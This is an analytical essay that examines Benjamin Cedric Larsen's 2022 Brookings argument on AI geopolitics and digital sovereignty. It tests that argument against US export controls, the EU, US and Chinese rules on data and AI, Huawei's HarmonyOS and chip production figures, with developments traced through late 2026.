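# Benjamin Cedric Larsen on the geopolitics of AI and the rise of digital sovereignty

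## Larsen's argument and its main terms

*The geopolitics of AI and the rise of digital sovereignty* is an essay about how rivalry between governments is changing the technology behind artificial intelligence (AI). Benjamin Cedric Larsen, who researches how the United States and China govern AI, wrote it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published it in early December 2022. Larsen argues that the United States, China and the European Union (EU) each want control over the data, software and computer chips that AI needs, and that they are breaking up a previously connected digital world as they pursue it.

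Larsen came to the subject through China. According to his profile at Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC (*Benjamin Cedric Larsen*), he took a dual master's degree in Beijing, worked in China for the Danish Foreign Ministry and in the technology industry, and was a visiting researcher at Stanford from March 2019 to March 2020. For his doctorate at Copenhagen Business School, he compared the American and Chinese cases in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He then led AI projects at the World Economic Forum. His Brookings author page (*Benjamin Cedric Larsen*) lists him as a writer for its series The Economics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. By March 2026 he was the Forum's Lead for AI Safety, according to Cognizant's *When AI Agents Make the Call* (2026).

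### The terms

Larsen defines digital sovereignty as "a nation's ability to control its digital destiny". It may extend to the whole AI supply chain, which includes the data, software and hardware that AI needs. As an example involving data, he cites China's 2021 privacy law, which he says requires companies operating in China to store their data there, a duty lawyers call data localisation. The definition is loose, since an ability comes in degrees and no state has it over the entire chain. In much of the essay, the term is better understood as an aim, as when Larsen writes of China's "long-term desire for achieving digital sovereignty".

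For example, a Chinese firm training a facial recognition model in early 2022 might have had a supply chain that included pictures from Chinese street cameras, A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and the programming framework PyTorch, which the American company Meta developed. Beijing would have had authority over the pictures but not over the chips or PyTorch.

Technological decoupling occurs when states deliberately separate technologies that used to work together across borders. In May 2022, for example, China's government told central agencies and state-subsidised companies to replace foreign manufacturers' computers within two years. The order also meant replacing Microsoft's Windows with Kylin, an operating system from China's National University of Defense Technology. Decoupling can lead to fragmentation, the division of digital technology into separate systems with their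 own rules, suppliers and standards. A government can order decoupling without bringing about fragmentation, since it may fail to build a usable system of its own.

Larsen also calls the three powers' approach "neo-mercantilist-like", but doesn't define the term. The mercantilists of early modern Europe saw trade as a contest in which one state's gain was another's loss, and Larsen thinks governments now see data, software and hardware in the same way. He thinks this is clearest in chips. In August 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to customers in China. That order was an export control, a government limit on selling named goods or technologies to foreign buyers.

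In a footnote, Larsen defines AI governance very broadly as the public and private management of AI, from innovation to use and regulation. The definition covers both subsidies for chip factories and China's 2022 rules on recommender engines, the software that selects and ranks what a user sees on a platform. This breadth lets him treat a privacy law and a chip subsidy as moves in the same contest.

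### How the argument runs

Larsen argues that the early web offered a chance at a single digital ecosystem for the whole world, but that governments then lost trust in one another, partly because they disagreed about what a state may do with data and AI. His clearest example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States, Canada, Australia, Britain and several other European countries shut out the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE because they feared that China's government would use the equipment to watch their citizens.

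A government that distrusts its foreign suppliers funds chip factories, keeps data at home and backs domestic software so that it can rely on those suppliers less. It may not intend any hostility, but its rivals cannot be sure, and they notice how much they still depend on it. Larsen writes that the trend towards digital sovereignty causes a fear of being cut off, which "then drives the trend further". When the United States blacklists more Chinese companies, for instance, China finds it harder to plan its economy around American components and has more reason to make its own.

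Scholars of international relations would call this a security dilemma, although Larsen does not use the term. One state's precautions look like threats to another, which then takes its own. The argument is forceful because it does not require anyone to want a divided internet. Each government can act sensibly, given what it does not know about the others, and together they can still produce one.

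The US government's decision in 2026 to block access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, fits this part of Larsen's account. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad reacted more to Washington's "kill switch" over the model than to the model's capabilities, and the episode strengthened the case for AI sovereignty in other countries.

But governments also build up their own technology for reasons other than fear of a rival. Larsen presents the European Chips Act as a response to the American CHIPS and Science Act and to China's ambitions. The European Commission proposed its act in February 2022, six months before the American one became law. The Commission may well have been watching the American bill as it went through Congress. But in its press release, which Larsen cites, it gave semiconductor shortages as a reason, and a shortage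 would have worried European carmakers even without distrust between governments.

As a result, Larsen argues, markets split as companies build for one system or another, and research ties weaken. His example is Microsoft Research Asia, a Beijing laboratory that trained several people who later led AI work at companies such as Baidu. He thinks this kind of cooperation is already suffering. He warns that countries with separate systems and rules will find it much harder to agree on how to govern more complicated forms of AI.

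Larsen gives the least support for that last step. The United States and the Soviet Union shared almost no technology and still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Separation might make agreement harder, because engineers and officials share fewer standards and colleagues, but Larsen does not show that it necessarily does.

### Huawei and HarmonyOS

Larsen's best worked example of the loop from mistrust to a cut-off, a loss, and then a push for independence is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In May 2019 the US government put the company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Google withdrew its Android services from Huawei's new phones the same month. Buyers outside China lost interest in phones without Google's apps, and Huawei put more effort into its own operating system,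 HarmonyOS.

The loss had a second cause, which Larsen leaves out. In May 2020 Washington also barred chipmakers from selling Huawei chips made with any American technology. Fortune (2021) reported that Huawei's phone shipments outside China fell 41% year on year in the last quarter of 2020. But its shipments inside China fell 44%, according to figures from the research firm Canalys in Tempo's *Huawei Smartphone Shipments Plummet Amid U.S. Sanctions*. Phones sold in mainland China had not carried Google's apps even before the ban, so the loss of Android services cannot explain that fall. Nicole Peng, an analyst who tracks the Chinese market, blamed supply and estimated that Huawei could otherwise have sold another 30 or 40 million phones that year.

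So the slump in sales is better evidence for Larsen's wider point than for the power of an operating system on its own, because chips were the dependency Huawei could least easily replace. The company stockpiled them before the ban took effect, at a heavy cost to its cash flow, and still ran short.

The later development of HarmonyOS partly supports Larsen. When he wrote in 2022, Huawei was on version 3, and the system's separation from Android was still incomplete. Only versions 5 and later contain no Android code, according to Gizchina's *HarmonyOS Hits 100 Million, but the Next Goal Is Harder* (2026). In November 2026, Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running those versions. In *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Liu and Zhang (2026) presented the number as proof that sanctions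 had not prevented self-reliance.

Market shares give a more mixed picture. Li Na (2026), in *鸿蒙中国市场份额超苹果iOS，软件概念股走强*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gave these figures from the research firm Counterpoint for phone sales in the third quarter of 2026:

| Operating system | Share in China | Share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 60% | 74% |
| Apple's iOS | 18% | 21% |
| HarmonyOS | 22% | 5% |

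HarmonyOS had overtaken Apple in China, yet most phones sold there still ran Android. Huawei built an alternative after Washington cut it off, while Chinese rivals that kept their access mostly stayed with Android. This supports Larsen's mechanism more strongly than it supports a general split. The split may still be hard to reverse. Huawei's chief scientist for HarmonyOS, Chen Haibo, told reporters that the system now had enough users to attract developers, who in turn attract more users. If he is right, lifting the sanctions would not bring Huawei back to Android.

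Larsen doesn't mention the broad controls that Washington announced in October 2022 on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. This is odd, because chips matter so much to his argument and the controls would have supported it. He covers the August order to Nvidia, and his footnotes run to 14 November, so he had time to add them. He also leaves out generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but that omission is easier to excuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, days before the essay came out. Chavez (2024) writes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that this release set off a global race to develop such products.

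### The opening scene and China's social credit system

Larsen begins the essay with the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for coordinating American and European policy on technology and trade, which first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. There, the two sides condemned social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and rewards or punishes them accordingly, and said that authoritarian governments were testing it. Science|Business' *US-EU agreement on artificial intelligence seen as a swipe at China* reported that many saw this as aimed at Beijing. Larsen agrees, and sees in it the beginnings of an alliance of democracies around human rights in AI.

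Larsen uses the scene to introduce the disagreement over values that, in his account, leads to mistrust. The scene also connects values to supply chains. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the officials asked one working group to address social scoring and another to bring U.S. and EU export controls closer together, and they promised a partnership on semiconductors.

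Larsen describes China's social credit system in a way that specialists had rejected years earlier. He writes that it draws on a wide variety of data to give each person a score, which determines what the person may do, such as buy a plane or train ticket. Jamie Horsley explained in *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real*, a commentary that Brookings itself republished, that there was no national score. Government agencies kept and shared blacklists of people and companies that had committed particular offences.

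*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, came to the same conclusion and was updated seven months before Larsen's essay appeared. It describes a patchwork that often ran on Excel sheets and human reports and used little big data. Blacklists in the government's 28 model cities held just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries concerned people who could pay a debt or a court-ordered fine but refused to.

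The travel bans are real, but they resulted from the courts' blacklist of people who defy their rulings, not from low scores. SCMP's *China’s credit system stops the sale* reported official figures of 20.47 million blocked plane tickets and 5.71 million blocked train tickets.

Some Chinese cities did try scoring. Vincent Brussee, in *China’s social credit score*, writes that the central government turned against these trials in 2019 and ruled that a score could not be grounds for a penalty. He says the surviving schemes resemble an airline's loyalty programme. That comparison may be too reassuring. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, who did fieldwork between 2019 and 2022 in a city of one million people. The city's government scored every adult under 389 rules, and residents with the lowest rating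 faced police monitoring. Two thirds of the severe political offences on the list involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities ran local systems, and this city's tracked the widest range of behaviour. Larsen's description therefore roughly fits one unusual city but not the country as a whole.

The confusion also occurs in China. In August 2026 the columnist Liu Xinhai complained in Caixin (*“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？*) that a well-known Chinese economist had mixed up public credit records, bank credit reports, court defaults and platform ratings in a video for the public.

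Larsen's argument still holds after the correction, but it needs a different example. China's government does watch its population in ways that American and European officials object to, and the MERICS researchers consider its camera networks and the police data platform in Xinjiang far more invasive than social credit. Larsen discusses facial recognition later in the essay, and it would have been a sounder opening example.

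Brussee also points out that China itself pledged to ban the use of AI for social scoring, so the three powers had the same stated position on the practice that the TTC singled out. Mistaken beliefs can still drive mistrust, so the loop may continue anyway. But if part of the mistrust rests on a mistake, better information could remove that part, and there is somewhat more room for agreement than Larsen allows.

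## How the EU, the US and China govern data and AI

Larsen spends much of his Brookings essay on the rules for data and AI in the EU, the US and China, to show how far the three disagree. He calls the European regime "holistic", the American approach "light-touch" and the Chinese regime "budding".

Four laws make up the European regime. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people rights over their personal data, and Larsen credits it with inspiring later laws in California and China. The AI Act, still a draft when he wrote, sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. It bans those with unacceptable risks, such as social scoring, and requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to pass an assessment. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, need only tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the lowest-risk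 systems, such as spam filters, face no new requirements. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) stops the largest platforms from using their hold on consumer data to keep competitors out. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms responsible for how they handle illegal and harmful content. Larsen sees a commercial motive as well as a concern for rights, since Europe has few technology giants of its own and hopes that regulating foreign ones will benefit European firms.

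Larsen finds that the US federal government leaves companies in charge of data and AI. When he wrote, the country had no national privacy law, and only five states had passed comprehensive ones. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Cities and states had filled some of the gaps with different rules. For example, San Francisco and Boston banned their police from using facial recognition, and New York City required employers to have hiring software audited for bias.

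China's data and AI rules were newer, and Larsen expected them to expand. He focuses on the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021, which borrows from the GDPR, and on the rules for recommender engines that took effect in March 2022. In his account, the Chinese government, unlike those of the EU and the US, also steers companies from the inside by taking small stakes in them and filling board seats with Communist Party members.

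### One recommender engine under three sets of rules

The table sets out the main duties that a hypothetical short-video app would have under the laws in Larsen's essay. The app chooses each user's next clip from what that person has already watched. It has 50 million monthly users in each of the EU, the US and China, enough to make it a "very large" platform under the DSA. The Chinese column follows *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project.

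| | China | EU | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the feed | Publish its purpose, basic principles and main workings | Set out the main ranking criteria in the terms of service | No general duty |
| Opting out | Offer an off switch or a feed that ignores personal traits | Offer at least one feed without profiling | No general duty |
| Approved content | Show "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups | No such duty | No such duty |
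| Outside checks | File details of the algorithm with the regulator and undergo a security assessment | Assess risks every year and pay for an independent audit | No general duty |
| Largest fine | 100,000 yuan, about $15,000 | 6% of worldwide turnover | None |

Chinese users had the right to opt out, at least on paper, before European users did. When the Chinese rules took effect, a commentary in Caixin called the opt-out a global precedent, though its author also expected the rules to be hard to put into practice. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began only in August 2023, months after Larsen's essay appeared.

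The two opt-outs look alike, but the Chinese one does less for the user. When someone in Shanghai turns off personal recommendations, the app stops matching them against a profile of their past viewing, but the rules still require it to fill its front page and trending list with content that fits the official line. The same rules forbid the company to manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion, which leaves that power with the state.

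The fines in the table are also a poor guide to Chinese enforcement. The 100,000-yuan ceiling applies to the opt-out, the filing duty and some others, but not to the duty to promote approved content, which officials enforce under other laws. Regulators can also suspend an app's updates in serious cases, which a video platform would presumably fear far more than a $15,000 fine.

In the United States, the main concern for the app was the courts. Larsen describes Texas and Florida laws that restricted platforms' power to remove posts, and the platforms' argument that the First Amendment protects choosing what to show as speech. He leaves the dispute open. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority agreed with the platforms that curating a feed can be protected expression.

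That victory also exposed platforms to legal risk. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok over videos that its algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting a "blackout challenge". The judges reasoned that Section 230 does not cover recommendations that are the platform's own speech, because the law covers only other people's speech. An American recommender engine may therefore carry more legal risk than Larsen's phrase "little oversight" suggests, although the risk comes from lawsuits and differs between courts.

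### Does Chinese law keep data in China?

Larsen's claim that PIPL imposes data localisation on companies operating in China is too broad for the law as it stood in 2022. According to DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), Article 40 applies this duty to operators of critical infrastructure and to organisations that handle more personal data than a limit set by the regulator, and Article 36 applies it to state bodies. Everyone else may send personal data abroad if they have a genuine need, obtain separate consent where consent is the legal basis, and use one of several legal routes, such as a standard contract with the foreign recipient.

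Article 40 of PIPL, for instance, required a Chinese bank or power company to keep its customers' addresses on a server in China, but did not require this of a Danish furniture company with 20,000 Chinese customers. China's Cybersecurity Law had already required operators of critical infrastructure to store such data in the country since June 2017, as Networks Asia's *New China Cybersecurity Law comes with data protection fangs* explains.

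Larsen also does not distinguish data localisation from limits on exports, but a company that must store data in China can sometimes send a copy elsewhere. Even an operator of critical infrastructure may export personal data once the transfer has passed a government security assessment. The assessment gives Beijing a veto over some exports, which matters a great deal for sovereignty but is much less restrictive than a general duty on companies to keep all their data in China.

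After the essay came out, China made exports easier. Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translates the new rules, which took effect in March 2024. They work by counting the people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January:

- Below 100,000 people, with no sensitive data, a company needs no assessment, contract or certificate.
- Between 100,000 and 1 million people, or with sensitive data on fewer than 10,000, it needs a standard contract or a certificate.
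- From 1 million people, or 10,000 with sensitive data, it needs the security assessment.

Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment whatever the number. Some transfers are exempt at any size, including those needed to book a flight or hotel, deliver a parcel or manage a company's own staff. The Danish company could now send its customer list to Copenhagen without signing the standard contract, but it would still have to tell its customers and protect the data. Free trade zones may draw up "negative lists" of data that need approval and let companies export the rest. Shanghai expanded its list in May 2026, which China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) describes as a further easing for foreign businesses.

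In July 2026, Shanghai's regulator revealed that it had fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for exporting personal data without meeting the security assessment requirements. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest fine yet under China's data export rules. Flight and hotel bookings are exempt, so the author infers that Ctrip also exported data it didn't need for bookings, but the regulator gave no details.

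The following month, the national regulator proposed rules for companies that handle data on at least 10 million people and whose work affects national security, the economy or public welfare. Companies it designated would have to store personal data from their Chinese operations in China, in a data centre whose legal representative or ultimate controller is a Chinese citizen. Larsen said PIPL already required something close to this of everyone. But the law firm Reed Smith notes in *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026) that the 2024 exemptions would still apply, so even these companies could send some data abroad without an assessment. The consultation closed on 7 September 2026, and the firm expected a final version soon.

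Europe also restricts exports of personal data. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million under the GDPR, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data without adequate safeguards. The fine was several hundred times Ctrip's, though someone who had read only Larsen's essay would probably expect the Chinese fine to be larger.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

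Larsen observes that in 2022 the EU and China both favoured active regulation of AI, while the United States did not. He predicts that American and European rules would be "better aligned" if Congress passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems before and after they start using them.

Congress has not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which its supporters introduced in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The newest version covers automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025), which has backed the bill from the start. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee in June 2025 and the House sent its own version to committee that September. A year later, both were still in committee.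 The bill's prospects were never good because all eight Senate sponsors and all 31 House sponsors listed by LegiScan were Democrats, while Republicans controlled both chambers.

Larsen only said what would follow if the bill passed, so its failure does not prove him wrong. But the bill would have aligned the United States only partly with the EU. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission require impact assessments, which resemble some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It would not have banned a list of uses, as the EU does, or required companies to certify a high-risk system before selling it.

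### The three regimes at the end of 2026

Larsen's account of Europe has held up best. He expected the AI Act to take effect by 2024, and it entered into force that August. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists the same four tiers of risk, along with nine banned practices. One of the bans, which applies from December 2026, covers "nudification" apps and other systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Larsen overstates the role of independent audits, because the final Act allows companies to assess most high-risk systems themselves.

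The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI since Larsen wrote. They were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 with an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

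The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. The delay therefore mainly affects the high-risk tier, where Larsen saw "new forms of oversight and control".

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus only delayed the Act's excessive demands. If so, Larsen's description of the rules will be accurate again once the delay ends. His account of the motive needs more revision, because he presents European regulation as a way to help European companies compete, whereas by 2026 EU lawmakers were citing competitiveness as a reason to lighten the rules.

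China's AI regime has moved past its early stage. The recommender rules that Larsen describes already covered generative AI, since they defined recommendation algorithms to include "generative or synthetic–type" systems, and Article 9 required platforms to label synthetic content that lacked a label. Beijing has built on both provisions. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata.

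Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions* traces the filing duty in both sets of rules to the recommender rules of 2022. A company that had registered its video feed would therefore have found the paperwork for its chatbot familiar. Officials are also enforcing the newer rules. HexCode (2026) reports in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* that cases the regulator published in September 2026 concerned unlabelled AI content and a business reselling access to large models. Larsen was right to give the recommender rules so much space, and his claim about data storage is the main thing to correct in this account.

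His description of the United States is now the least accurate of the three, although much of it is still true. The country has no general federal AI law like the EU's. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

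US states continued to regulate AI regardless. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most capable ("frontier") models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, when a similar Illinois law also takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Europe's AI Act likewise makes developers of the most capable models manage serious risks and report incidents, so state laws have produced some of the alignment that Larsen hoped would come from Congress.

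The US federal government does not take a light-touch approach when it sees a threat to national security. It decided to block access to Anthropic's model Fable, and a 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of the app's American data and recommender engine to a new joint venture, in which it kept just under 20%. Congress restricted who could own the recommender engine without ever regulating how it recommended videos.

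Washington has also begun to control exports of data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling bulk sensitive data to buyers in China and five other countries, including Russia and Iran. Data counts as bulk at low thresholds, such as precise locations from more than 1,000 devices or health records on more than 10,000 people. Cloud contracts and other deals that would give Chinese companies access to this data must meet security requirements.

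China's limits apply to exports to any country, while the American rule covers only certain countries, so an American data broker may still sell the same records to a buyer in Brazil. The American rule is also a national security measure, not a privacy law. When it took effect, no federal law gave Americans a general right to stop brokers from selling their location histories to other brokers.

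## Export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency

Washington began restricting exports of bulk data only in 2025, but it had restricted exports of chips and other components for years before Larsen wrote. He argues that these earlier limits strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency, which Washington wants to frustrate. In the Brookings essay, he describes the growing number of Chinese companies on the Entity List as "incentivizing China to continue toward its goal." By "continue," he means that the restrictions reinforce a drive that had already begun.

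Larsen's American evidence begins in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended using "choke points" to slow China's progress in semiconductors. He treats the August 2022 order that stopped Nvidia from selling A100, A100X and H100 chips to China as one of these choke points, but the order covered finished chips, whereas the commission had mainly wanted to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China. A Chinese company that cannot buy an A100 has a reason to buy from Huawei, but Huawei will have few chips to sell if its manufacturer cannot buy the machines. Larsen considers the reason to switch to domestic chips but not the ability to make them, and much of the later argument over export controls is about which of these they affect more.

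Larsen cites China's May 2022 order to replace foreign computers, as well as several Chinese substitutes for foreign software. In 2020 China's industry ministry endorsed Gitee as the domestic alternative to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Developers can use Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore instead of Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch to build and train neural networks.

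Gitee fits Larsen's argument well, because in July 2019 GitHub had restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, and Chinese programmers could see that the same might happen to them. PaddlePaddle fits less well, since Baidu released it in 2016, nearly three years before Huawei went on the Entity List. Anyone can also copy and keep PyTorch's free code, so the US government could not easily cut off access to it.

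### Did American restrictions cause the drive?

Larsen dates China's national chip fund to 2014, eight years before the order to Nvidia. Its goal was to make China a world leader in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. American controls therefore did not create the drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have strengthened it. The fund's first round raised about 139 billion yuan and its second, in 2019, about 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. This growth is consistent with Larsen's argument, but the rising cost of chip factories could also explain it.

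Chinese officials were also worried about depending on foreign suppliers before the controls. China's 2016 innovation strategy described other people's control of "key and core technologies" as a problem, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Such documents rarely named the technologies or said who controlled them. In April 2018 the US government cut the telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers, which nearly destroyed it before President Trump relented that summer. The state-run Science and Technology Daily then published a detailed series on "chokepoint" technologies, which covered 35 of them according to the newsletter The Asymmetric. China's main science funding body also launched an emergency project on the problem.

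A much larger study of Chinese documents found a similar change in 2018. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who took part in it, describes the results in *Why China is going it alone on technology*, from his newsletter Programmable Mutter. The researchers collected just under half a million articles on science and technology from newspapers run by Chinese government bodies, and used software to track two groups of phrases from 2005 to 2022. One group covered technological security, with phrases such as "network security" and "data sovereignty", and the other covered decoupling, with phrases such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

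The security phrases appeared at a fairly steady rate until late 2013 and then jumped. The decoupling phrases jumped even more sharply in 2018. In official policy documents, "network security" likewise spread after 2013 and "chokepoint" after 2018. Farrell connects the first jump to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, and the second to the ban on ZTE.

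He also warns that this is "correlation, not causation". The researchers considered Xi Jinping's rise to power as an explanation for the changes but found it unconvincing. It seems more plausible for 2013, when Xi had just become president, than for 2018, when he had held the post for five years.

The 2018 result supports Larsen's claim about restrictions. The 2013 result supports only his broader point about mistrust, because Snowden exposed spying and nobody had cut off China's supplies. A government may want its own technology because it distrusts what it can buy, even if it doesn't fear losing access. China created its chip fund in 2014, the year after Snowden's disclosures and four years before the ZTE ban.

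Larsen also has experimental evidence that he doesn't describe in the essay. In October and November 2021, an online experiment for his doctoral thesis surveyed 3,146 people, a representative sample of China's internet users. Reminders of the technology race with the United States made people more willing to share their data with Chinese companies and more inclined to trust those companies with it. The reminders also led people to put a lower value on images of their own faces. Larsen attributes these changes to nationalism, and notes that cheaper facial data lowers the cost of developing AI.

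The experiment suggests that rivalry can help China collect data as well as give it a reason to make chips. Because randomly chosen participants saw the reminder, the experiment is better evidence of cause than the timing of phrases in newspapers. But the reminder was about the technology race in general, not export controls, and people who say they would share a photograph may not do so.

### The controls since October 2022

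US policy has mostly become stricter since Larsen wrote, but the Trump administration twice reopened sales of chips that China could not otherwise buy.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce restricts advanced chips and the machines for making them |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the limits, ending sales of chips that Nvidia had adapted for China |
| December 2024 | Commerce restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
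| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200 |
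| November 2026 | Commerce restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

In the first years of the controls, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed within the limits. The 2022 rule applied to chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with slower links. In 2023 the Commerce Department stopped considering link speed, so the ban covered the A800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but plenty of memory, making it better for running models than for training them.

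As Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Washington reversed its ban on the H20 after only three months. By then Beijing wanted the chip less. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Beijing's reaction is what one would expect from Larsen's argument.

Nvidia sent the H200 chips it sold to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips. It still had American approval and had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

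The day before, the Commerce Department had announced a rule on rented chips. Until then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading Nvidia chips could rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

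The rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales already in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

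### Can controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that China will take years to replace American chips, and that the United States will have far more computing power in the meantime. This argument is compatible with what Larsen says about incentives. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, uses it to oppose selling the H200 to China. CFR estimates that exporting three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

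The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia.

The controls explain much of this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia's manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, can therefore fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei even more. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

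Even Huawei's existing chips rely heavily on foreign suppliers. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Production figures for 2025 therefore overstate China's progress in making its own chips.

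Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans. Huawei had shelved its global rollout of AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to a September headline, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

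Lower spending by Chinese companies also contributes to the gap, according to a later Brookings commentary. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have less computing power than American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should sell to China, and called giving up that market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, but Larsen's argument gives this position some support, because a Chinese developer who can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to help Huawei improve its own. The Washington think tank CSIS took a middle view after the H20 ban in April 2025. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*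 accepted that such measures "might buy time" but argued that the United States also needed to invest in talent, education and research.

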